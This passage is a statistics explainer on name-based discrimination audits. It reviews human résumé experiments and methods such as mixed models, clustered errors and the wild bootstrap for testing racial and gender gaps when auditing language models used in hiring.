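*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003), the best-known name audit of human employers, includes enough detail for anyone to try these diagnostics. The researchers sent fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They typically sent four résumés for each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name.

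For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, choosing those most concentrated in one racial group. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to describe a person with a given name, and dropped names that did not convey the expected race. Maurice and Jerome were dropped because many people did not perceive them as Black, though they were common among Black babies. Nine first names remained for each combination of race and sex. Applicants with White names got about 50% more callbacks.

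The final version of the study, published in 2004 with slightly revised data, covers 4,870 résumés. These are its callback rates by first name, in percent, with three rows of calculations added at the bottom:

| White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily 7.9 | Aisha 2.2 | Todd 5.9 | Rasheed 3.0 |
| Anne 8.3 | Keisha 3.8 | Neil 6.6 | Tremayne 4.3 |
| Jill 8.4 | Tamika 5.5 | Geoffrey 6.8 | Kareem 4.7 |
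| Allison 9.5 | Lakisha 5.5 | Brett 6.8 | Darnell 4.8 |
| Laurie 9.7 | Tanisha 5.8 | Brendan 7.7 | Tyrone 5.3 |
| Sarah 9.8 | Latoya 8.4 | Greg 7.8 | Hakim 5.5 |
| Meredith 10.2 | Kenya 8.7 | Matthew 9.0 | Jamal 6.6 |
| Carrie 13.1 | Latonya 9.1 | Jay 13.4 | Leroy 9.4 |
| Kristen 13.1 | Ebony 9.6 | Brad 15.9 | Jermaine 9.6 |
| **Average of names: 10.0** | **6.5** | **8.9** | **5.9** |
| **Standard deviation between names: 1.9** | **2.6** | **3.4** | **2.3** |
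| **Standard deviation expected from chance: 2.1** | **1.7** | **3.4** | **2.8** |

Ebony got more callbacks than Emily and more than four times as many as Aisha. But each woman's name went out on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70, and at callback rates this low, a few replies can change a name's rate a lot. Brad's 15.9% comes from about ten callbacks. The last row of the table shows how much the rates would vary by chance if employers treated all nine names in a group identically. In three of the four groups, the actual spread is about that large or smaller.

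Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that Black women were the exception, using a formal test that accounted for résumés sent to the same advertisement. For Black women, they rejected the hypothesis that all the names in the group had the same effect. They could not reject it for the other groups, but they warned that samples this small could easily hide a real pattern.

Their standard errors accounted for résumés sharing an advertisement but not for those sharing a name, so a by-name analysis is worth doing. Comparing the nine White women's names with the nine Black women's names gives a gap of 3.5 percentage points and a t of 3.3 (p ≈ 0.005). For men, the gap is 3.0 points and t is 2.2, at the edge of significance. Across all 36 names, the gap is 3.2 points and t is 3.8 (p < 0.001). If all 4,870 résumés were counted as independent, the same gap would be about 4.1 standard errors from zero,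 so treating names as a sample weakens the evidence only slightly, and the racial gap holds up for names like these.

The callback data differ from the one-odd-name example because they are noisier. Both have about 200 observations per name for the women. A callback is a yes-or-no outcome that is nearly always "no", and most of the variation has nothing to do with the name. Even among Black women, names account for only about 0.6% of the variance between résumés. A model that scores every résumé from 0 to 100 is much more consistent, so differences between names can matter far more with the same number of observations.

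The leave-one-name-out estimates are also reassuring for women, with gaps between about 3 and 4 points. For men, they range from 2.1 points without Brad to 3.4 without Jermaine. But dropping one name at a time can miss the combined effect of two. Leaving out Jay alone gives a gap of 2.4 points, while leaving out both Brad and Jay gives 1.3, about one and a half standard errors from zero. Removing the two highest White names is bound to shrink the gap, though, and White men's names show almost no variance beyond chance. Shrinkage therefore lowers Brad's estimate from 15.9% to about 9%. It raises Aisha's only from 2.2% to about 4.2%, because the differences between Black women's names look partly real.

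If the researchers had used five women's names per group instead of nine, the gap in these data could have been as small as 0.4 points or as large as 6.6, depending on the names. The smallest gap comes from the five highest Black names and the five lowest White names, which are Emily, Anne, Jill, Allison and Laurie, the same five that the invented accountant audit used. The largest comes from the five lowest Black names and the five highest White names. These are the extremes, and much of the difference between them is chance, but a reader who saw only one of the two results couldn't know that.

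A much larger experiment has since tested whether such differences between names are real. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. They started with the earlier study's nine names per group and added ten more from a North Carolina database of speeding tickets, choosing common names for people born between 1974 and 1979. More than 90% of the people with each name had to be of one race. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Within each of the four groups, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the first name made no difference (all p-values were at least 0.24). One of those groups was Black women, so the variation among their names in the earlier study may have been partly chance or may have disappeared in the two decades between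 the experiments.

The test could have missed real differences of around 1 percentage point between names, because each name went out on about 1,100 applications, which leaves a chance standard deviation of about 1.3 points in its contact rate. Differences of that size would hardly affect the conclusion about race, because with 38 names per race, a standard deviation of 1 point between names would contribute only about 0.23 points to the standard error of a gap of about 2 points.

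In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used the same names to illustrate a more flexible form of shrinkage, which estimates the distribution of the names' true contact rates from the data without assuming a bell curve. The rates clustered around two values, one for White names and one for Black names. They then graded the names under a rule that penalised a wrong ordering of two names four times as heavily as it rewarded a correct one. For a single pair, this means ranking one name above the other only if the ranking is more than 80% likely to be right. The procedure produced two grades, which strongly predicted the race a name signals but not the sex. An auditor would hope to see this pattern before making a claim about groups, because a few influential names would have shown up as extra clusters or as names with the wrong grade.

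### Other names, no gap

The racial gap was missing from a 2016 experiment by Deming and colleagues with 10,484 résumés, although changing the names should not change the result if employers treat distinctively Black names so uniformly. The experiment was mainly about how employers value degrees from for-profit colleges, but it also varied race through names. *Greg vs. Jamal* (Simonsohn, 2016) reanalysed the data. The overall callback rate was 8.2%, the same as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, but White applicants got 0.4 percentage points fewer callbacks than the others (p = 0.44). The confidence interval ran from 1.3 points against White applicants to 0.5 points in their favour. The older study would have had only a 9% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.5 points.

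Deming and colleagues had used different names. The older study's Black names, such as Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal, sounded lower-class to Simonsohn, while newer ones like Malik, Darius and Andre did not. He did not want to rely on his own impression ("I am a Chilean Jew with a PhD"), so he asked 202 online workers to compare one Black name from each study. They judged the newer names to be higher in status, by a wider margin than he had expected. He then asked 201 other people to identify the race and gender of some of the names. They perceived the newer Black names as Black somewhat less often than the older ones, but still far more often than the control names. Simonsohn did not expect that difference alone to make discrimination vanish, so he favoured social class as the explanation.

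He was right to call this conclusion tentative, because the two studies differed in many respects besides the names. Because of a programming error, Deming and colleagues could not tell their Black résumés from their Hispanic ones. Employers might have discriminated against Black applicants and favoured Hispanic ones, which would have hidden the gap in the combined group. The result also varied by type of job. Where employers did not require a degree, as in the older study, White men's callback rate was 4 percentage points lower. Where they did require one, the confidence interval included an advantage of 2.5 points for White applicants, close to the original gap.

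The two studies' results are about 3.6 points apart, while the by-name standard error of the original gap is only about 0.9 points. If the newer names vary as little among themselves as the older ones, a gap this large is probably not due to luck in which names were drawn, as it was for the two experimenters in Coleman's thought experiment. More likely, the researchers sampled different parts of the population of Black names, and one part sounds lower-class than the other. A by-name standard error cannot account for this, because it describes how results would vary between random draws from one population, and neither team drew its names at random.

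The evidence for class itself is mixed. Simonsohn noted that three studies that replicated the gap also used Black names that sounded lower-class to him, such as Latoya, Tanisha and DeShawn. But Bertrand and Mullainathan had looked up what share of the mothers who chose each name had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have got more callbacks. In all four groups the correlation went the other way, though with at most nine names per group, none of the correlations was significant. The uniform contact rates in Kline and colleagues' experiment also count against a strong class effect, since family background varied among their names too. But all their names were highly distinctive, so they may not have included many that sounded as middle-class as Malik and Andre.

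How consistently people associate a name with a race is related to class, as Gaddis showed in the largest of these perception surveys. He gave 7,881 online workers lists of first names, some with surnames, and asked them to write down the race or ethnicity they associated with each. When a typically Black surname followed, more than 95% of respondents identified DaShawn and Tanisha as Black, but fewer than 65% identified Lyric and Jasmine as Black. Even with such a surname, a quarter of the 80 Black names fell below 75%. Respondents perceived names in the lowest quarter by mother's education as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for names in the highest quarter.

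Names can therefore differ in their effect even if employers respond only to race. Suppose employers call back applicants they believe to be Black 3 percentage points less often, and treat everyone else alike. A name that 91.8% of employers recognise as Black will then show a penalty of about 2.8 points, and a name that 59.5% recognise will show a penalty of about 1.8. An auditor who uses both kinds of name will find that callback rates vary by name within the Black group, and one who uses only the less recognised kind will underestimate the effect of being perceived as Black. But the measured penalty would still be more than half its full size, which supports Simonsohn's view that weaker recognition alone is unlikely to have removed the gap.

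These percentages come from surveys of people, so an auditor cannot assume that they apply to a language model. A model may associate a name with a group even when most people find the name ambiguous, or fail to make the association when the name is rare in its training text.

Surnames also affect how people perceive race from a name. In Gaddis's survey, respondents perceived Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time when no surname was given, 82.5% with a typically Black surname and 66.5% with a typically White one. Gaddis points to three audits of for-profit degrees, including his own and one by Deming and colleagues, that were run at about the same time and in many of the same cities but reached quite different conclusions about race. The third, by Darolia and colleagues, gave Black applicants generic or White first names, indicated their race only through surnames such as Washington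 or Jefferson, and found no discrimination. Gaddis's respondents still perceived White first names as White 67.9% of the time when a typically Black surname followed. If employers read names in the same way, most of them would have taken the Black applicants in that audit to be White.

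## Mixed models with names as a random effect

Clark's min F′ combines two simpler tests to treat both participants and words as samples, but many researchers later reported the two tests separately. An auditor runs one of these tests when she compares groups of names across a set of résumés.

### F1, F2 and min F′

Suppose an experimenter times 20 people as they each respond to 20 nouns and 20 verbs. For the F1 analysis, she averages each person's times over the nouns and over the verbs, then tests the difference across the 20 people. For the F2 analysis, she averages each word's times over the people, then tests the difference between nouns and verbs across the 40 words. F compares the difference between conditions with the variation that chance would produce, and with two conditions it is the square of t. F1 treats the words as fixed, so it allows for people who are unusually quick with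 nouns but not for unusually easy words. F2 treats the people as fixed and does the reverse.

Clark's min F′ combines the two:

min F′ = F1 · F2 / (F1 + F2)

This is the same as saying that 1/min F′ = 1/F1 + 1/F2, so the formula adds the uncertainty that comes from people to the uncertainty that comes from words. With two conditions, min F′ has one degree of freedom in the numerator. In the denominator it has

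(F1 + F2)² / (F1²/n2 + F2²/n1)

where n1 and n2 are the denominator degrees of freedom of F1 and F2. They reflect how much independent information the estimate of chance variation rests on, and the fewer there are, the larger F has to be.

Baayen and colleagues analysed an artificial data set with eight participants and eight words, four words in each condition. F1 is 7.41 with 7 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.03), F2 is 2.17 with 6 (p ≈ 0.19), and min F′ is 1.68 with 9.35 (p ≈ 0.23). A researcher who looked only at F1 would report an effect, though the eight words vary too much to support one.

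Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated many experiments with no true effect to see how often each test gave a false positive. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. Min F′ was very conservative when words varied little or when people hardly differed in their response to the treatment, because random noise contributes to the denominators of both F1 and F2 and min F′ therefore counts it twice. This double counting hardly matters when words differ a lot, but it matters a great deal when nearly all the variation is noise.

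Many researchers instead accepted a result if F1 and F2 were both significant. Forster and Dickinson found that this still produced too many false positives. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain that F1 can be significant because of differences between words and F2 because of differences between people, so both can be significant when there is no effect. If F1 and F2 are both 5 with 20 degrees of freedom, each has a p-value of about 0.04, but min F′ is only 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.12. In simulations by Baayen and colleagues with 20 participants and 40 words, F1 alone gave false positives 23.8% of the time at a nominal 5%, and requiring both tests to be significant reduced this only to 9.9%.

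The rule became common anyway. Hutchinson, Wei and Louwerse, in *Avoiding the language-as-a-fixed-effect fallacy*, point out that F1 and F2 were meant as intermediate steps towards min F′. They cite a count showing that 120 of the 220 articles mentioning F1 and F2 in the *Journal of Memory and Language* from 1993 to 1997 reported only those two. In their own count for 2012 to early 2014, 30 of 56 relevant articles still reported F1 and F2, while 26 used mixed models.

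### The paired test across profiles

Suppose an auditor submits 40 profiles under each of ten names, five per group. For each profile, she subtracts one group's average score from the other's, then runs a paired t-test on the 40 differences. This is the F1 analysis, with profiles in place of participants and names in place of words. The by-name analysis corresponds to F2.

The paired test compares each profile only with itself, but all 40 differences involve the same ten names. If the five names sampled for one group happen to score well, they raise every difference by the same amount. This shifts the average without adding to the spread that the test uses to measure chance.

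If an auditor tests ten names on 40 profiles, with one call for each combination, and the standard deviation is 1 point between names and 5 points between calls, the paired test gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. The correct figure, which includes variation between names, is 0.81, so the false-positive rate is about 22%. With 400 profiles, the rate rises to about 63%, because more profiles reduce the paired test's standard error but not the variation between names.

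### A mixed model for an audit

A mixed model handles both kinds of variation in one analysis by estimating how much each contributes. Baayen and colleagues illustrate this with invented response times for three people and three words, where the delay before each word is either long or short. One person takes 475 milliseconds to respond to one word after a short delay. The average response after a long delay is 522.2, and a short delay saves 19.0. This person is 26.2 faster than average, but the short delay helps her 11.0 less than it helps other people. The word is 28.3 faster than average. The remaining 15.4 is noise:

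475 ≈ 522.2 − 19.0 − 26.2 + 11.0 − 28.3 + 15.4

The researcher sees only the 475 and has to infer its parts from the pattern across all the responses. Baayen (2004), in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, explains that ordinary regression would need a separate coefficient for every participant but one, whereas a mixed model describes their differences in average speed with a single standard deviation. The worse problem for an auditor is that ordinary regression cannot estimate a group effect alongside an unrestricted coefficient for each name, because the name coefficients can reproduce any difference between the groups. A mixed model can separate the two because it assumes that name effects are drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of zero.

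For an audit with several names and several templates, a suitable mixed model is

`score ~ group + (1 | name) + (1 + group | template)`

This is the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R. The `~` means "depends on". A term in brackets is a random effect. The part after the bar identifies the units that differ, and the part before it lists what differs between them, where 1 stands for the average score.

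The first term, `group`, is the fixed effect the auditor wants to estimate. `(1 | name)` is a *random intercept*, which lets each name's average be higher or lower than its group's. Its variance is the name variance. In `(1 + group | template)`, the 1 lets average scores vary between templates, and `group` adds a *random slope*, which lets the gap between the groups vary too. An auditor who uses several profiles also needs `(1 + group | profile)`, because both the scores and the gap can vary between profiles.

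With N names per group, T templates and m calls for each combination of name and template, the gap has a variance of

2σ²_name/N + σ²_slope/T + 2σ²_name×template/(N·T) + 2σ²_call/(N·T·m)

The third part covers names that do unusually well or badly under a particular template, which the auditor can account for by adding `(1 | name:template)` to the mixed model. Suppose she uses five names per group, four templates and 50 calls per combination, or 2,000 calls in total. If call noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the other three sources have standard deviations of 1 point each, the four parts are 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Making more calls per combination would reduce only the last part, which comes from call noise.

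Leaving out the random slope is a serious mistake. Comparing groups within a template cancels differences between templates in average score, but not differences in the size of the gap. According to Barr and colleagues, leaving out variation that is unrelated to the treatment tends to reduce power, while leaving out variation that can itself create a gap produces false positives. In their simulations, when people or words differed in their response to the treatment, mixed models with only random intercepts always generalised worse than separate F1 and F2 tests, and in many cases worse than F1 alone.

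There is no random slope for group over names because the names are nested in groups. A slope would describe how much a given name's score changes when it moves from one group to the other, but no name appears in both. Barr and colleagues give the same reason for words, since a word cannot belong to both of the word types under comparison. Many different values of the slope variance would fit the data equally well. The random intercept for names already contains all the variation that matters here. (An auditor who suspects that names vary more in one group than in the other can estimate a separate name variance for each.)

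The random effects change if the auditor signals the group through surnames. If "Jasmine" appears with both a typically Black and a typically White surname, first names are crossed with groups and need a random slope for group. Surnames are then nested within groups and need a random intercept.

Names are also crossed with job types, so an auditor who asks whether the racial gap differs between managerial and clerical jobs needs a random slope for job by name. Barr and colleagues had advised researchers that a random slope for an interaction is impossible and unnecessary if any factor in the interaction varies only between units, as group does here because each name belongs to one group. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, later called this advice technically correct but inadequate. A name can't have a slope for the interaction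 of group and job, but it can have one for job alone. If a few names in one group do badly in managerial jobs, that variation can look like an interaction. The name term should therefore be `(1 + job | name)`.

The same reasoning applies when the auditor tests several language models. A name may score low in all of them or only in one, so the analysis needs `(1 | name:model)` as well as `(1 | name)`. If she wants to draw conclusions only about the language models she tested, she can treat them as fixed and estimate a gap for each. If she wants to draw conclusions about language models in general, she also needs `(1 + group | model)`, but a handful of models from a few companies gives little information about language models in general.

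Interactions of this kind can be large. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a mixed model to the scores of seven language models on tests in more than 60 languages, with random terms for languages, models and their combinations. On reasoning tasks, the combination of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3% of the variance, more than the models themselves did. This shows why an auditor should not assume that one offset per language model is enough, although the study did not concern names.

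Mixed models also handle missing answers better than the older tests. When Baayen and colleagues deleted 20% of their simulated data at random, the mixed model's false-positive rate was 5.2%. This is reassuring when calls fail for technical reasons, but not when a language model refuses to answer, because it might refuse more often under some names than others.

The estimated group effect describes an average name under an average template, so it need not hold for every name or template. Baayen and colleagues give the example of a medicine that helps some patients and harms others, so that its average effect is zero. An audit could find no average gap but a large slope variance if the language model favours one group under some templates and the other group under others. The auditor should report the slope variance as well as the gap.

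### Matched pairs of names

Auditors sometimes match names in pairs, one from each group, so that the two are equally common or equally long. It then seems natural to give each pair a random intercept:

`score ~ group + (1 | pair)`

But this intercept captures only what the two names in a pair share. If both names score five points above average, perhaps because both sound old-fashioned, the intercept accounts for it. This shared component does not affect the comparison, because it cancels when the auditor subtracts one name's score from the other's. The gap between the two names also varies from pair to pair, and the intercept does not account for that variation.

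Suppose an audit has four pairs, with gaps of 5, −3, 4 and −2 points, and the auditor makes 200 calls per name with a call noise of 5 points. The average gap is 1 point. With only a random intercept for pairs, the mixed model gives a standard error of about 0.27 and a t of 3.8, which looks conclusive. But the four gaps vary so much that the standard error of their average is 2.04, which gives a t of 0.5.

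The solution is a random slope for group, `(1 + group | pair)`, which lets the gap differ between pairs. A similar model is `(1 | pair) + (1 | pair:group)`, a form that Baayen and colleagues use for participants and conditions. Since each combination of pair and group is a single name, the last term is a random intercept for names. An auditor can therefore avoid the mistake by always including `(1 | name)`, with or without a term for pairs. Some psycholinguists argue that careful matching makes such terms unnecessary, but that depends on how much of the difference between names the matching removes.

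A reader told only that researchers "used a mixed model" cannot know whether they allowed for this. Barr and colleagues imagine a journal editor who receives a paper claiming that cats prefer tuna to liver, based on "a mixed effects model with random effects for cats and recipes". The editor cannot judge how far the result generalises without knowing which effects the researchers allowed to vary between which units.

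In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) audited hiring in Japan by converting 60 anonymized résumés into the standard Japanese format and asking five language models to rate each from 1 to 10 for two jobs. They paired 12 male and 12 female first names by frequency rank and gave every candidate the surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). Hoffstedde and colleagues wrote that using 12 names for each gender let them attribute any difference to gender rather than to associations with particular names.

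The paper's mixed model has gender as a fixed effect and random intercepts for résumé, language model and name pair. If "name pair" is a factor with 12 levels, as the wording suggests, the confidence interval does not allow for variation in the gender gap from pair to pair. If each of the 24 names has its own level, the interval does allow for it. The paper justifies the random effects by noting that résumés and language models recur in the data, but does not mention that names do too.

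The result may well survive a correction. In a t-test on the average gaps of 12 pairs, 0.162 points would be significant if the gaps had a standard deviation below about 0.25 points. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.74 for individual comparisons between a man's and a woman's name. When the researchers redacted the names, which made the two prompts identical, random variation alone produced a standard deviation of 0.57. That leaves a standard deviation of about 0.47 for real differences in the gap between pairs, résumés, language models and their combinations. The result would lose significance if pairs alone accounted for about 30% of that remaining variance, which is possible but not obviously likely. This estimate is rough because the redacted condition excluded GPT-4o, one of the five language models.

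The number of pairs used for the main result is also unclear. The design produces 7,200 comparisons between a man's and a woman's name in each condition, but the main paired analysis has only 2,976. If that analysis used five of the pairs, for instance, the limit would be 0.13 points instead of 0.25.

The intercept-only structure raises the same issue for language models. The standardised gap was 0.383 in GPT-4o but 0.072 in Llama 3.3 70B, where it was not significant. Treating the five models' gaps as five observations still gives a t of about 4.2 for their average (p ≈ 0.01), so the preference for women's names does not seem to depend on one or two models. But all five models received the same names, so their agreement is not evidence about other names.

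### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many audits ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview an applicant, instead of a score. Baayen warned psycholinguists against analysing such data with methods designed for continuous measurements, and *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) extends crossed mixed models to yes-or-no data. The usual choice is a logistic mixed model, which uses the same fixed and random terms to predict the log odds of a "yes". This keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 and accounts for the greater chance variation in rates near 50% than in rates near 2%.

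In a logistic mixed model, the group effect is the difference in log odds between typical names from each group, not the difference between the groups' average rates. Suppose a typical name in one group gets an interview 50% of the time and a typical name in the other group 27% of the time, a difference of 1 in log odds. If name effects have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, the average rates across all names are 50% and about 30%. The gap is then 23 percentage points for typical names but about 20 for the groups as a whole. An auditor who wants to describe the groups should average the predicted probabilities over the distribution of names, rather than just convert the coefficient to a probability difference for typical names.

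### How many random terms to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal* random-effects structure, which includes every random intercept and slope that the design allows. They base this partly on simulations, which *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models* summarises. The simulations varied the number of items, whether the treatment varied within or between items, and whether it had an effect. Barr and colleagues then analysed the same data with min F′, F1, the two-test rule and several mixed models. Maximal models controlled false positives and had good power, even when the simulated population had none of the slope variation the models allowed for. Choosing the random terms by testing them on the data added little or no power.

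Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, accept that leaving out random slopes can cause false positives, but argue that a maximal model can lose substantial power when the data do not support all its terms. They prefer to select the random effects with a statistical criterion. Complex models can also fail to converge, meaning the software cannot reach a final set of estimates. This usually happens because the data contain too little information for the number of parameters, so switching algorithms will not help much.

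The disagreement is older than mixed models. Forster and Dickinson suggested testing for variation between words and between people's responses to the treatment, then choosing F1, F2 or min F′ accordingly. Clark considered a similar proposal, which was to test whether people respond differently to the treatment and use F2 if the test found no differences. He thought this was an unnecessary risk, even with a lenient threshold for keeping the extra variation.

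For names, the auditor should follow Barr and colleagues and keep the random effect even when a test finds no significant name variance. The test can be non-significant simply because there are few names, and dropping the name term on that basis restores the call-level analysis. The standard likelihood-ratio test is also biased towards dropping the term. Baayen and colleagues explain that a variance cannot be negative, so the null value of zero lies at the edge of the possible range and the usual p-value is too large. They still recommend the test, and report that in their experience it almost always favours keeping a random effect for words. However, that experience comes from experiments with dozens of words, and an audit may have only five names per group.

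If the mixed model does not converge, a safer term to remove is the correlation between a template's average score and its gap, which `(1 + group | template)` also estimates. The auditor can drop it and keep both variances. Barr and colleagues note that the results then depend on how she codes the groups, so she should check that coding them as 0 and 1, for example, gives similar results to coding them as −0.5 and 0.5. With only two or three templates, even the slope variance can barely be estimated, so she could treat the templates as fixed and limit her conclusion to those wordings.

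### When the estimated name variance is zero

A name term can be in the formula and still have no effect. The software estimates the name variance from how much the name averages vary beyond what call noise alone would produce. If they vary less than that, the estimate is exactly zero, and the mixed model gives the same standard error as a call-level analysis. The software may report a "singular fit" or "boundary" warning, which auditors can easily overlook.

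With five names per group, a standard deviation of 1 point between names and 5 points between calls, and 20 calls per name, this would happen in about 18% of audits. With 200 calls per name, it would happen in about 0.1%. Extra calls do help here, because they make real differences between names easier to tell from noise.

Hoffstedde and colleagues report that all their main mixed models produced boundary warnings, so at least one variance in each was at or near zero. They don't identify which, but the name pairs are the most likely candidate, because the other variances should be larger. One language model gave average scores of about 3.8 and the others between 6.5 and 7, and the 60 real résumés presumably differ in quality. A near-zero variance for pairs would be mildly reassuring, because if names varied a lot and independently of each other, some pairs would contain two high-scoring names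 and others two low-scoring ones, and the pair averages would differ. But a random intercept for pairs doesn't capture differences that cancel within a pair, so a near-zero variance does not replace an estimate of how the gap varies.

An auditor who gets a name variance estimate of zero should report it and check the result with a by-name analysis, which uses the observed spread of the name averages even when call noise could explain it. Another option is a Bayesian mixed model, which averages over a range of plausible name variances instead of relying on one estimate. Uppadhyay and colleagues did this. With very few names, however, the result depends heavily on the auditor's prior assumptions about how much names differ.

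### Degrees of freedom with few names

Even a good estimate of the name variance is uncertain when it comes from a handful of names. A *Wald interval* ignores this uncertainty by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, as if the standard error were known exactly. In a balanced audit with one template and N names per group, the auditor has only 2N − 2 degrees of freedom, and she should use the corresponding value from the t distribution instead of 1.96:

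| Names per group | Degrees of freedom | Correct multiplier | False positives with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.30 | 19% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.78 | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 2.31 | 9% |
| 10 | 18 | 2.10 | 7% |
| 20 | 38 | 2.02 | 6% |

Simulations by Baayen and colleagues show the same problem. When they tested the mixed model's t with nearly as many degrees of freedom as observations, the false positive rate at a nominal 5% was 8.8% with eight participants and eight words, and 5.5% with 20 participants and 40 words. They advise treating a t above 2 as a good informal sign of significance in data sets with hundreds or thousands of observations. That advice suits typical psycholinguistic experiments, but it would mislead an auditor who has 100,000 calls and only ten names.

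When several sources of variation contribute, no simple count gives the degrees of freedom. The *Satterthwaite* correction approximates them by weighting each source by its share of the variance and by how precisely the data estimate it. The formula for the denominator degrees of freedom of min F′ is an early use of this approximation. In the example with ten names, four templates and 2,000 calls, the Satterthwaite correction gives about seven degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.4. The *Kenward–Roger* correction also adjusts the standard error, which tends to be too small when the variances are estimated from few units. Standard software offers both corrections for linear mixed models, and in a balanced audit with one template, both normally agree with the by-name t-test.

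Baayen and colleagues were sceptical of such corrections. They argued that the test statistic does not exactly follow a t distribution in unbalanced data, so no number of degrees of freedom is correct, and they noted that one commercial program offered six ways of calculating that number. They preferred to simulate a range of plausible values for all the parameters, though in their own simulations this was too cautious, with false-positive rates of about 3% instead of 5%. For an auditor with few names, an approximate correction is still much better than none. But it cannot help when the estimated name variance is zero, because the Satterthwaite method may then give thousands of degrees of freedom, as if every call had used a new name.

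## Tests for audits with few names

With three to ten names per group, a mixed model has little data for estimating the name variance. Several tests avoid estimating it separately. In the accountant audit, where five names averaged three points more than five others, the call-level analysis gives a p-value of about 0.000002, while the tests below give p-values between 0.18 and 0.21.

### Comparing the name averages

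A by-name t-test compares the gap with the spread of the ten name averages:

t = gap / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N), with 2N − 2 degrees of freedom

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the name averages in the two groups. In the accountant audit they are 12 and 9.5, so t is 3/2.07 = 1.45 with 8 degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.19, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 7.8 points.

When every name has the same number of calls, a mixed model with a random intercept for names gives the same gap and standard error as the t-test, unless it estimates the name variance as zero. The t-test treats the templates as fixed, because averaging over them hides how much the gap varies from one template to another.

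Refusals and unreadable answers can leave some names with fewer calls. The by-name test still counts every name equally, while a mixed model gives more weight to names with more calls. Suppose one of five names has 2,000 calls and the others have 20 each, with standard deviations of 1 point between names and 5 points between calls. Averaging all the calls together would give the first name 96% of the weight, and the group average would have a variance of 0.94, almost as high as if the group had only that name. Counting names equally gives a variance of 0.40, and the best possible weights give 0.36, so the by-name test loses little precision.

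Which answers are missing can matter more than how many are missing. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Only 251 of about 248,000 answers broke the required format. But in one model's run, dropping them would have removed mainly answers involving minority names, non-elite universities and late calls. Facchini instead recovered them all with a fixed rule.

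The t-test also assumes that names vary equally in both groups. If one group's five names did not vary at all, the false-positive rate would be about 8% instead of 5%. Welch's t-test largely corrects this by lowering the degrees of freedom when the spreads differ.

### Clustering by name

Clustered (or cluster-robust) standard errors suit audits that vary other attributes as well as the name. The auditor runs an ordinary regression on all the calls, with the group and any other attributes as predictors, then calculates the standard errors from the total residual for each name. Clustering doesn't change the estimated gap.

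With few names, these standard errors are too small. The formula requires each name's distance from the true average of its group, but the auditor can only measure its distance from the average of the sampled names, which is closer to them on average. With N names per group, the squared distances are on average only (N − 1)/N as large as they should be. If a group has just one name, the distance is zero, and the formula treats that group's average as known exactly. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

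Most software partly corrects for this by multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the total number of names. In a balanced audit with normally distributed name averages and no group effect, the false-positive rates after that correction are:

| Names per group | Using 1.96 standard errors | Using a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
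| 10 | 7% | 6% |

Better corrections include CV2, which gives exactly the by-name standard error in a balanced audit, and CV3, which is computed by leaving out one cluster at a time and is slightly more cautious. MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer CV3, which gives 2.20 points instead of 2.07 in the accountant audit. They also reject the rule of thumb that 50 clusters are enough, because a few very large clusters, or very few clusters in one group, can make the results unreliable even with 200 clusters.

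Auditors who borrow methods from field experiments may cluster on the wrong unit. Lahey and Beasley advise researchers who send several résumés to one employer to cluster on the employer. The nearest equivalent in a language-model audit is the profile, but clustering on profiles alone does not account for variation between names.

Two-way clustering accounts for both names and templates. The auditor calculates the variance of the gap clustered by name, adds the variance clustered by template, and subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of the two, which she would otherwise count twice. Clustering only by combination would have the same flaw as clustering by vignette. The subtraction occasionally produces a negative variance. The method also needs enough names and enough templates, so it won't work for an audit with three templates, however many names it has.

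### The wild cluster bootstrap

Instead of correcting the standard error, the auditor can find out how large t tends to be in artificial audits with no group effect and equally few names:

1. Fit the regression with the group effect set to zero and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each name. Heads leaves all of that name's residuals alone, and tails reverses their signs.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted scores, then calculate the gap and its clustered t.
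4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial audits with a t at least as far from zero as the real one.

The artificial audits have the same flawed standard errors as the real one, so the flaw largely cancels in the comparison. With ten names, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of coin tosses, few enough to check them all. In the accountant audit, 186 of these patterns give a t-statistic at least as extreme as the real audit's, so the p-value is 0.18.

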